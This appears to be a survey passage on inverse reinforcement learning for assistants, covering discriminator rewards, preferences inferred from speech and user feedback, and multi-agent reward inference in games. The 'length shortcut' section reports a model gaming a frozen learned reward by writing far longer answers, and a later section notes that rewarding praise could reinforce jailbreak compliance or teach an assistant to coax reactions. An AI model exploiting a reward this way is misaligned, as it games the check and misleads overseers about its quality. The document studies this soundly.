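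It is also unclear why PARED works after fine-tuning. If it succeeds by making the model more like the demonstrations, the model's features should move closer to theirs. This happened when PARED started from the released Qwen model, where a standard measure of the distance between the two distributions fell by 69%. When PARED started from the fine-tuned model, the distance was much lower at first but then tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, even as the judge viewed the model more favourably. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than closer imitation, perhaps from higher helpfulness and harmlessness scores or from a style the judge favours.

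### The length shortcut

PARED's readable weights proved useful when the reward went wrong. Wiliński and colleagues trained a discriminator for each audience once, froze it, and used it to train the fine-tuned Qwen model. The weights on length and its square were all positive, at 2.57 and 2.75 for adults and 3.75 and 0.88 for children. GPT-5.1's answers must have been longer than the Qwen model's in ways that the other features didn't explain, so length was a good way to tell them apart.

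Training a model on the learned reward can exaggerate the features that the discriminator uses to recognise human answers. The model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. For adults, the two length terms alone make the odds of being a demonstration about ten times as high for an answer of 1,480 tokens as for one of 574, though the products of length with other features change this figure somewhat. By the end of training, the discriminator scored the model's answers above real demonstrations in about 92% of comparisons. The model's win rate against the released model was 58.1%, down from 79.0% after fine-tuning alone.

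Retraining the discriminator throughout, as the adversarial loop requires, fixed the problem. Each refit gave half the weight to the original data and half to the model's recent answers, paired with matching demonstrations. Once the model starts writing very long answers, length is no longer a sign of GPT-5.1, so the discriminator gives length less weight and the incentive to write at length disappears. With refitting, answers averaged 648 tokens at the end of training, the discriminator's accuracy was close to chance, and the win rate was 85.8%. The judge preferred this model's answers to those of the model trained on the frozen reward 84.2% of the time.

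Refitting makes it harder to identify what the reward is. The frozen discriminator applied a fixed but incorrect standard for good answers. The refitted one works because it keeps changing to correct the current model's faults, so its final weights reflect those faults more than what makes an answer good. The company could not safely use those weights to train another assistant.

Removing length from the features also prevented the problem. With the other seven features, the win rate after fine-tuning was 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with refitting. Starting from the released model, the win rates were 83.2% and 84.6%. Both were well above the 72.1% that PARED reached with all eight features, although the researchers judged the two sets of models in separate batches. A designer who knew in advance that length was misleading could have left it out and frozen the reward. But the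 designer would have to find every such feature before training, which was feasible only because there were just eight to check.

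## Reading preferences from what users say

When a customer clicks on a flight, they show which of the flights on the screen they prefer. If they ask for "the JetBlue flight" instead, they also hint at why. To use that hint, an IRL method needs a behaviour model for speech, which is an assumption about how people with a given reward choose their words.

### A model of the speaker

In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) tested such a model on a flight-booking game in which they assigned, and so knew, every player's reward. Pairs of online workers played a customer and a booking assistant. The customer saw eight weights, each drawn at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, for features such as the airline, the price and the number of stops. Both players then saw three flights, and the customer described the best one in their own words. In each later round,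 with three new flights, the assistant either guessed the customer's favourite or asked for another description. Both players gained from a right guess and lost from a wrong one, so the customer had reason to identify the current flight and also to convey their general tastes.

The speaker model gives each utterance $u$ a probability that reflects both purposes:

$$P(u \mid \theta, M) = \eta \sum_{\xi} P_{\text{refer}}(u \mid \xi, M)\, P_{\text{opt}}(\xi \mid \theta, M) + (1-\eta)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

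$\theta$ is the customer's weights, $M$ is the set of flights on offer and $\xi$ is one of them. $P_{\text{opt}}$ is the probability that someone with these weights wants flight $\xi$. It can follow the Boltzmann rule, but in the experiments the customer always wants the best flight. $P_{\text{refer}}$ is the probability of using $u$ to point to that flight, and $P_{\text{reward}}$ is the probability of using $u$ to describe the weights themselves, whatever flights are on offer. $\eta$, which Lin and colleagues set to 0.5, is the share of speech that concerns the current choice. As in Bayesian IRL, Bayes' rule then uses the utterance to give every candidate reward a probability, and these probabilities become the prior for the next round.

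Suppose a customer choosing between JetBlue in the evening for $300, Delta in the morning for $150 and Delta at noon for $200 says "the JetBlue flight". The program initially considers three kinds of customer equally likely: those who want JetBlue, those who want to leave late and those who want the lowest price. The first two would choose the JetBlue flight, and the third would choose the $150 flight. The program also assumes that the customer is equally likely to be picking a flight or describing general tastes. In this example, customers picking the JetBlue flight call it "the JetBlue flight" half the time and "the evening flight" otherwise. Customers describing their tastes say "the JetBlue flight" 80% of the time if they want JetBlue and 10% of the time if they don't. The phrase then has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65$ for a customer who wants JetBlue, 0.30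 for one who wants to leave late and 0.05 for one who wants the lowest price. Because the three kinds of customer were equally likely at first and these probabilities add up to one, they are also the program's new beliefs.

| What the customer wants | Inferred from the flight alone | Inferred from the description alone | Inferred from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| A late departure | 50% | 10% | 30% |
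| The lowest price | 0% | 10% | 5% |

We can't tell from the flight alone whether the customer likes JetBlue or likes evening flights. If we used only the description, we would overestimate how much the airline matters, since the customer may have named it just to identify the flight quickly.

Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 utterances and measured how often the inferred reward picked the right flight from 1,000 new sets of three. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Inference from the flight alone reached 52.8%, inference from the description alone reached 57.8%, and the full model reached 59.1%. Most of the 6.3-point gain over the flight alone therefore came from treating words as descriptions of a reward. That gain was largest after one or two utterances, because people mention their strongest preferences early. They then tend to repeat them, while each new flight provides evidence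 about all eight features.

The comparison somewhat understates the value of actions, because nobody in the game clicked on a flight. The program had to work out from the words which flight the customer meant, and the component that did this was right only 74% of the time. When Lin and colleagues skipped the rounds it had misread, the full model's lead over the description alone grew by about four points, to six points after six utterances. A booking site that records both words and clicks could gain more from combining them.

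The game also made speech unusually informative. The customers could read their preferences off the screen and had a reason to share them. The test also used only the 91 highest-scoring games out of 813. Real customers may not know how much an extra stop bothers them until they see the price of avoiding it. The method is still IRL, because it explains observed behaviour, in this case speech, by inferring a reward that can predict choices among new flights.

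### Replies to an assistant

People rarely describe their preferences clearly to a language-model assistant, but they do react to its answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort these reactions into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Some came from WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and the rest came from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models. In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and very little of it was positive.

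Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found far less. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The two teams sampled and labelled messages differently, and they also interpreted replies differently. Liu and colleagues treat a request for missing information as a complaint. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement, and so as mildly positive. If a customer of the support assistant asks "And what's the second charge for?", the message could be labelled negative under Liu and colleagues' scheme but mildly positive under Peng and colleagues'. The behaviour model is now part of the labelling instructions, where it is easy to overlook.

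Peng and colleagues went on to build an explicit reward. Their language model sorted replies into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They dropped the neutral ones, which left about 186,000 answers with a label $y$ from 1 to 4. They then trained a model to estimate, for each answer $x$ in its context, the probability that the label exceeds each level, and defined the reward as

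$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1 \mid x) + P(y>2 \mid x) + P(y>3 \mid x)$$

This is the expected label. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Training on the thresholds uses the order of the levels without assuming that they are equally spaced, although the final formula does assume this.

This counts as IRL only in the broad sense that includes RLHF. It doesn't treat the user as a decision-maker or model what a person with a given reward would have typed. It is closer to El Asri and colleagues' method of learning from scored dialogues, except that here a language model produces the scores from users' replies.

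The resulting model, WildReward, had mixed results on tests of reward models. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a more polished wrong one, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, lower than seven of the eight. Peng and colleagues think WildReward did well on RM-Bench because users often complain about long, wrong answers. That may be right, but WildReward was also built on a newer language model than its competitors, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

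Better evidence comes from varying only the data. With the same number of examples, drawing them from ten times as many users consistently produced a better reward model. Logs have this advantage over a small team of annotators.

Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had the model write eight answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, and trained it to prefer the answer WildReward scored highest over the one it scored lowest. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference pairs, chose the answers. When they prepared the pairs in advance instead of using the model's latest answers, the average rose only to 58.6.

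Users often complain when an assistant refuses a dangerous request, so a reward learned from their replies will penalise refusals. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for complaints about justified refusals, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. With the corrections, the smaller version of WildReward scored a proper refusal higher 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. But its accuracy at favouring helpful answers to harmless requests fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The complaints were accurate evidence of what those users wanted, so in changing the labels, the researchers replaced the users' wishes with a judgement about which wishes an assistant should satisfy.

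### Changing the answers without a reward

Other methods use replies to change the assistant directly. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a language model can often fix its answer once it has seen the user's complaint. For each recorded answer, they compute how likely the model was to write each token, and then compute it again with the user's next message added to the prompt. The difference tells training what to change:

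$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $y_{<i}$ is the part before it. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

In one example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet and complains when the model replies with a full sentence. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 before seeing the complaint and 0.06 after. Then $A_i = \ln 0.1 = -2.3$, and training discourages the model from continuing past "YES". If the user had changed the subject instead, the two probabilities would be about the same and training would hardly change the model. The researchers found this pattern in a small set of illustrative cases.

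This is an alternative to IRL that produces a new policy but no reward that anyone could inspect or apply to another model. Kleine Buening and colleagues do prove that, under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model interprets replies, the log-ratio for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. But those assumptions amount to a behaviour model, and the experiments don't test whether real users satisfy them. The normalising term can also differ between answers, so the log-ratio isn't simply the reward even in the ideal case.

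Kleine Buening and colleagues trained mainly on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat. WildFeedback's creators had filtered WildChat for signs of feedback and used the selected conversations to build preference pairs. Training on such pairs is another way to change a policy without a separate reward, but Kleine Buening and colleagues used the conversations themselves. They repeated the experiment with the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

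| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on WildFeedback | Trained on random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and most shrink or disappear without the filtering. They seem to come from the users' replies. When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-4B on the logged answers alone, many of which older GPT models had written, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. With the replies, it rose to 46.1.

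The method adapted to individuals much faster. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B's answers beat those of the untrained model more than 85% of the time. However, one language model both played the user and judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the method would learn from a person whose replies are less consistent. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately steer such a model toward unsafe behaviour.

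### Why the same replies can make a model worse

Liu and colleagues had already found reasons for caution. They took requests that had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers. In one version it saw only the request. In the other it also saw the original answer and the user's complaint. They then fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 examples of each kind. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions, while WildBench has longer and more detailed requests from real users. With data from WildChat, the scores were:

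| Training examples | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered afresh | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst of the three kinds of training on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows detailed instructions less closely. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model trained to give the vegan recipe in response to the original request learns to assume something most people asking for pasta don't want, because the complaint is good evidence only about that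 one person's reward.

Praise caused problems too. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and many of those in LMSYS were attempts to get around a model's safety training, with users encouraging the model whenever it complied. Simply reinforcing praised answers would reinforce that compliance, and rewarding good reactions could also teach an assistant to coax them out of people.

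Some of the noise came from the labelling. In the fully annotated conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Two human annotators agreed with each other much better, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.70.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suggest a different explanation, that the feedback works but the judges miss the improvement. They planted errors in good answers, such as reversing a condition in a piece of code, and asked models to revise them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors unaided and 95.6% when the feedback explained how to fix them. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% and 77.9%. With 1,000 real complaints, feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

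They then had a stronger model choose between the two revisions, without seeing the complaint, in cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem. On the real complaints, it chose the successful revision only 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The stronger model tended to miss the same faults that the revising model had missed, and to favour changes of style.

The evidence from planted errors is strong, because the researchers knew what was wrong and their automatic check of the repairs agreed well with human annotators (0.81). For real complaints, agreement was only 0.24. The check also tested whether a revision had addressed the feedback, which favours revisions written with the feedback in view, even when the user was mistaken. So the 34% may partly reflect bad labels. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train any model. Biased judging could explain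 part of the earlier result, but the same GPT-4 judge scored both benchmarks, and the complaints helped on one and hurt on the other. Bias could be the whole explanation only if it were much worse on WildBench's harder requests.

If judges do have this weakness, the reward models used in IRL may have it too. A reward model is also a judge built on a language model, and it has to score new answers without seeing the user's reply. It may therefore miss exactly the faults that only users could point out.

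### Separating corrections from personal requests

The pasta example suggests deciding how widely each piece of feedback applies before learning from it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with a filter, and a language model judged that only 47.9% of real feedback should apply to everyone asking the same question. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into parts and sorts them into three types. A "Fix" is a requirement for every acceptable answer to the original request. A "Spec" is a compatible preference that an acceptable answer could ignore. A "Null" gives no reliable guidance about the original request.

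Suppose a customer replies to the support assistant: "That's last month's bill, not this month's. Could you put it in a table? And how do I change my address?" If the customer had asked about this month's bill, the correction is a Fix, the request for a table is a Spec and the new question is a Null. Only the Fix should change how the assistant answers everyone. Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts of real user feedback in the WildReward data as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls.

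The method, SLIFT, trains two small add-ons to the same model. The first is trained on the Fixes, using a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' technique, and writes a default answer. The second is trained on the Specs. It takes only the request and the default answer as input, and either leaves the answer alone or recommends a change. Like the technique it builds on, SLIFT changes a policy without inferring a reward. But its distinction between Fixes and Specs is also relevant to inferring rewards, because it separates what nearly everyone asking a question wants from what one person wants on one occasion.

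With real feedback, SLIFT raised Ministral3-14B's score by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and left its MMLU-Pro score almost unchanged. When Li and colleagues sent Fixes and Specs through the same add-on, the AlpacaEval score fell from 66.4 to 64.6, well beyond the variation between runs. This supports the view that learning personal requests as general rules does harm, though the harm here was small. Deciding when to do nothing mattered more, as the IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6 without examples of answers that needed no change.

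The method gained more from simulated users. On MemoryBench, a test in which a language model writes the feedback, it raised Qwen3-8B's average from 49.2 to 55.9, while training on whole messages raised it only to 49.6. But 97% of the tasks in that data had feedback that was relevant, specific and actionable, compared with 50% in the real data. Results from simulated users are therefore a poor guide to how much a method would learn from real ones.

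### Words compared with clicks

Recommender systems allow a more direct comparison, because many store both what people chose and something they wrote. Collaborative filtering, the usual way to use the choices, recommends items that people with similar histories liked. These recommender systems have long used text mainly for the "cold start", when a new user has little or no history. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) noted that controlled comparisons between written preferences and item-based methods were still very limited.

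*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared three ways to represent a user: a table of past interactions with items, a free-form written profile, and a short list of features that a language model extracted from the profile. Predictions from text were much better than those from collaborative filtering when there was little history, and they remained competitive as the history grew. The extracted features kept most of the text's predictive power, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a reward that people can read.

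These results show that words are still useful once there are enough clicks to learn from. Clicks are also useful evidence of what people want. The best predictions came from combining all three representations, so the interactions must have contained information that the text lacked. Similarly, in the flight game, words were most useful at the start, and choices added more as the rounds went on.

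Collaborative filtering doesn't use all the information in clicks either. In its basic form it has no behaviour model, so it ignores what else was on the screen and where each item appeared. Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva, in an abstract among RecSys' *Accepted Contributions* (2026), note that items near the top of a list get disproportionately many clicks regardless of their relevance. An IRL method that accounted for position might learn more from the same clicks, a possibility that Cruz and colleagues' comparison doesn't address.

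Predicting what someone will choose is also different from knowing what is good for them by their own standards. A person may reliably click on stories they later regret reading, and a predictor that anticipates those clicks will score well whether it uses text or history. Text could help because people can write that they want fewer such stories, which clicks can't express. But many people never write this, and for them a system can use only their behaviour.

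## Conversation as a game between user and system

All the methods described so far model one party's decisions and treat the other party as part of the environment. The transition function must then account for everything the other party does, and it must stay fixed. Suppose customers discover that the support assistant offers a refund to anyone who complains three times. More of them complain three times, the company raises the number to five, and customers adapt again. A log of the whole period mixes data from several environments. A researcher who fits one transition function to it will average them and infer a reward from transition probabilities that no customer faced.

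Barlier, Pérolat and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Machine Dialogue as a Stochastic Game*, point out that an MDP suits a decision-maker whose environment doesn't adapt and has no stake in the result. A dialogue fits that description only if the user's behavior stays the same while the system learns and both want the user to succeed. Neither condition holds when a user haggles over a refund, because the user adapts to the system and the two want different outcomes.

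### Players, best responses and equilibria

A stochastic game extends the MDP to $n$ players, each with its own actions and its own reward:

$$\mathcal{G} = \langle S,\; A_1, \dots, A_n,\; T,\; R_1, \dots, R_n,\; \gamma \rangle$$

At each step, every player acts. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of the next state given the current state and all the players' actions, and player $i$ receives the reward $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. When players take turns, as in conversation, the waiting player takes a "listen" action, which does nothing.

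The value of a policy now depends on what the others do, so there is usually no policy that is best against everyone. A best response is a policy that is optimal given the other players' policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing its own alone:

$$V_i(s;\, \pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \;\ge\; V_i(s;\, \pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \qquad \text{for every player } i, \text{ state } s \text{ and policy } \pi_i'$$

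where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. If the others' policies are held fixed, player $i$ faces an ordinary MDP. This is why the single-agent methods can still work on a log from a period when the system didn't change.

Every discounted stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium. It may have many, and in some games every equilibrium requires players to choose at random.

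In a zero-sum game between two players, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a purely cooperative game, all players have the same reward. Everything else is general-sum. Laroche and Genevay (2017), in *The Negotiation Dialogue Game*, cover all three cases with one formula. Their players try to agree on one of several options, and agreeing on option $\tau$ gives player $i$

$$R_i = \omega_i - c_i(\tau) + \alpha_i \sum_{j \ne i} \big(\omega_j - c_j(\tau)\big)$$

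where $\omega_i$ is what an agreement is worth to the player and $c_i(\tau)$ is what that option costs it. The number $\alpha_i$ measures how much the player cares about the others. With two players, setting both $\alpha$s to −1 makes the game zero-sum, and setting both to 1 makes it fully cooperative. At 0, each player cares only about its own result. The refund case is general-sum, because the customer and the company both want the matter settled but disagree about the amount.

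### A guessing game with speech errors

An obvious way to allow for adaptation is to let both sides learn. In *Co-adaptation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2012), Chandramohan and colleagues outlined a framework in which the dialogue manager and the user simulator both improve over time as they adjust to each other. Barlier and colleagues objected that this still treats the two as independent learners. Each learns as if the other will stay the same for a while, so it may perfect a response to behaviour the other has already given up, and the process is not guaranteed to converge.

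They tested the objection on a zero-sum game between a simulated user and a dialogue manager. Each player has a secret number from 1 to 5 and tries to find the other's first. On its turn, a player asks whether the opponent's number is above or below the middle of the remaining range, and the opponent must answer truthfully. A player can also guess. A right guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and the opponent's score changes by the opposite amount.

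The players sometimes mishear. Barlier and colleagues simulated this by replacing 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of utterances with different ones. The listener also receives a confidence score, which tends to be higher for utterances heard correctly. A listener who answers the wrong question loses almost a whole turn, because the opponent can ask again. The listener can avoid this by asking for confirmation, which carries a penalty of 0.2. The penalty is meant to stop players from asking for confirmation forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, a player who did so would lose about 1.05, which is worse than losing the game.

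A state records whose turn it is (two possibilities), the type of the last utterance (five), the confidence level (four), and how many numbers each player still has to choose between (five possibilities per player). This gives $2 \times 5 \times 4 \times 5 \times 5 = 1{,}000$ states. Barlier and colleagues compared three algorithms, running 5,000 dialogues to measure each result.

| Algorithm | How it treats the opponent | What happened as errors rose |
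|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | As part of a fixed environment | Players did not learn to confirm, and dialogues became shorter |
| WoLF-PHC | As part of a changing environment, so it learns quickly when losing and slowly when winning | Players confirmed most often, but at a constant rate |
| AGPI-Q | As a player trying to minimise what it is trying to maximise | Players confirmed more often, and dialogues became longer |

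Only players trained with AGPI-Q, the algorithm designed for games, responded sensibly to noise. They also learned to risk a guess, however poor the odds, when the opponent was certain to win on the next turn.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Barlier and colleagues measured dialogue length and confirmations but don't report which algorithm would win against the others. AGPI-Q also learned from different data than the other two algorithms, which played 500,000 dialogues against themselves. Its 75,000 dialogues mixed random actions with a handwritten policy that already asked for confirmation when confidence was low. The claim that AGPI-Q's players reached an equilibrium therefore rests mostly on the theory of zero-sum games.

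The researchers wrote every reward in this experiment themselves and had no human participants. They solved the forward problem, using direct reinforcement learning for two players, and did not infer what anyone wants.

Laroche and Genevay's experiments show how much a good policy depends on the partner. They trained a negotiating system separately with each of five simulated users. The policy trained with one user earned 1.23 on average with that user but only 0.38 with another, while a policy trained with the second user earned 0.94 with that user. The two users followed the same rule, accepting any of their three favourite options, and differed only in whether the speech recogniser's confidence scores were informative. Laroche and Genevay planned to have people play the game online and to model them using imitation or IRL.

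### Monday or Tuesday

Barlier and colleagues end by sketching a general-sum game in which a user and a system arrange an appointment. Each has its own value for every time slot, and neither earns anything unless they agree on one. The game helps show what changes when the task is inference.

Suppose a user values a Monday appointment at 10 and a Tuesday appointment at 6. The system accepts Monday with probability 0.3 and always accepts Tuesday, and a refusal ends the conversation. Proposing Monday is worth $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ on average, and proposing Tuesday is worth 6, so the user proposes Tuesday. The user would propose Monday instead if the system accepted it with probability above 0.6.

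The user prefers Monday, but an observer who ignores the system's replies will see the user always ask for Tuesday and infer the opposite. An observer who knows the acceptance rates can conclude only that Tuesday is worth more than 0.3 times as much to the user as Monday, which is true but doesn't show which day the user prefers.

The observer also has to know the rules. If the user could propose Monday and then propose Tuesday if refused, with a discount of 0.9 for the delay, starting with Monday would be worth $3 + 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 6 = 6.78$, so the same user would ask for Monday first.

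So far this is a single-agent problem in which the observer failed to model the environment. It becomes a game because the system also chooses the 0.3 acceptance rate. Perhaps the system keeps Mondays free for urgent cases. If nobody asks for Monday, it has open slots and can accept 70% of requests. Users then switch to Monday, the day fills up, and the system becomes stricter again. The proposals and the acceptance rate determine each other, so neither can be explained alone.

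If every user proposes Tuesday, the log also contains no evidence of how often the system would have accepted Monday. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) reports a related limit. In some games, no method can learn equilibrium policies from recorded play alone, even with unlimited data and known transition probabilities. A record of equilibrium play may not show how one player would respond if the other acted differently.

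### Rewards that make the record an equilibrium

In multi-agent IRL, the researcher assumes that the recorded policies are in equilibrium and looks for rewards that would make them so. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the feasible reward set, which contains every list $(R_1, \dots, R_n)$ under which the recorded policies satisfy the equilibrium inequality above.

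When the recorded policies involve no randomness, every feasible reward has the form

$$R_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})\, V_i(s') - A_i(s, \mathbf{a})$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ lists everyone's actions and $V_i$ can be any function of the state. The term $A_i$ is zero when all the players take their recorded actions. It is zero or positive when only player $i$ departs from the record, since departing must not pay. When anyone else departs, $A_i$ can be any number at all. (Freihaut and Ramponi's printed formula also fixes the reward in this last case, which contradicts their own example.) The single-agent problem already allows many rewards, but a game adds this new freedom, because equilibrium play contains no evidence about what a player would earn if the others behaved differently.

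Their example is a coordination game, which is easy to recast as a conversation. Suppose a user and a voice assistant can each use short commands or full sentences, and both do best when they match. The first number in each cell is the user's reward.

| | Assistant: short | Assistant: full |
|---|---|---|
| User: short | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| User: full | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both the user and the assistant to use short commands, and also for both to use full sentences, because neither gains by switching alone. In a third equilibrium, each uses short commands a quarter of the time. Suppose the log shows only full sentences. A researcher can then infer that when one side uses full sentences, the other does at least as well with full sentences as with short commands. The researcher can't infer the reward when both use short commands, and could wrongly conclude that the user dislikes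 them when both sides would be better off using them.

In a single-agent MDP, all optimal policies have the same value, so it matters less which one the log contains. Here the equilibria are worth 3 and 1. Freihaut and Ramponi also show that an inferred reward can fit the observed equilibrium while removing the other one or creating new ones. They consider requiring the reward to fit all the equilibria of the original game, but a log usually contains only one, and computing even one is intractable in general-sum games.

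Because equilibria differ in value, comparing values is a poor way to test what a method has learned. Freihaut and Ramponi instead measure the most that any player could gain in the true game by abandoning the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{\pi}) = \max_i \max_{\pi_i} \; V_i(\pi_i, \hat{\pi}_{-i}) - V_i(\hat{\pi})$$

This gap is zero exactly when the learned policies are an equilibrium. A policy of always using full sentences would also have a gap of zero, even though both players could do better if they changed their policies together.

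More data of the same kind doesn't always help. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that when the observed behaviour is an exact equilibrium, no finite number of observations guarantees an accurate estimate of the set of rewards consistent with it, because a tiny change in behaviour can cause a large change in that set. In the appointment example, a user who never proposes Monday could value it at anything up to 3.3 times Tuesday. A perfectly rational user who proposes Monday once in 10,000 times must be indifferent between the two proposals, and so must value Monday at exactly 3.3 times Tuesday. In a log of 1,000 proposals, there is about a 90% chance that the second user never proposes Monday and so looks identical to the first.

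Barbara and colleagues describe two alternative assumptions that avoid this problem. The first is that players use each of their actions either never or with at least some minimum probability. The second is that players are only in an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount $\alpha$ by changing strategy. The second assumption makes the set learnable, but the number of observations required grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so assuming that players are nearly perfect requires many observations.

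### When players choose with some randomness

Entropy regularisation gives each player a bonus for varied behaviour. The result is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player is Boltzmann-rational given what the others do. The value of each action is an average over the other players' actions, and $\beta$ measures how reliably a player picks the better option. Every action now has nonzero probability, so the jump that Barbara and colleagues found disappears. We can also infer how much better one action is than another from how often each appears in the log, whereas under an exact equilibrium we could infer only which is better.

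Freihaut and Ramponi work through the coordination game with $\beta = 0.5$ for one player and $\beta = 1$ for the other. In the conversational version, the user then chooses short commands 78% of the time and the assistant 89%. Suppose an observer knows both values of $\beta$ and knows that the two players have symmetric rewards. Let $x$ be what a player gains by matching a partner who uses short commands, and $y$ the gain from matching one who uses full sentences. The user's choices and the assistant's choices each give an equation:

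$$0.89x - 0.11y = \frac{1}{0.5}\ln\frac{0.78}{0.22} \approx 2.53, \qquad 0.78x - 0.22y = \ln\frac{0.89}{0.11} \approx 2.09$$

The solution, $x \approx 3$ and $y \approx 1$, is correct, but these are only differences. Adding 9 to what each player earns whenever its partner uses full sentences wouldn't change anyone's behaviour, since a player can't choose its partner's action. But it would make mutual full sentences worth 10, compared with 3 for mutual short commands. So even with a perfect estimate of $x$ and $y$, the observer can't tell which convention the players prefer.

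In general, a reward function has more unknowns than the log can determine. If two players have ten actions each, the log provides nine independent ratios for each player in each state, but a reward function can assign a different number to each of the 100 pairs of actions. Freihaut and Ramponi find that, without further assumptions, the log determines at most a player's reward averaged over the other player's actions.

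They also say that regularisation makes the equilibrium unique, which is too general. It does so in zero-sum games, and in other games when choices are random enough. With $\beta = 1$ for both players, the coordination game has one equilibrium, where each player uses short commands 94% of the time. With $\beta = 5$ it has three, with rates of about 1%, 17% and nearly 100%.

Stronger assumptions can make it possible to determine the reward uniquely. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a zero-sum game in which the payoff is a weighted sum of known features. If the two players have ten actions each, this gives 18 linear equations, which determine the weights uniquely if and only if the number of independent equations equals the number of weights. The method requires a known $\beta$. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) tries to infer $\beta$ together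 with the reward.

Another approach is to watch the same player with different partners. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) splits each player's reward into what it wants for itself and a weight on what the others want, much as Laroche and Genevay do. A new partner changes the consequences of the player's actions, so a reward that explains its behaviour with one partner may not explain it with another. If each player appears in two sufficiently different groups, its own reward can be recovered up to a constant. This can take as few as three groups in total. The tests used random games and a simulated kitchen. The theory assumes that players already know what their partners want, which is a strong assumption for a customer and a company's assistant.

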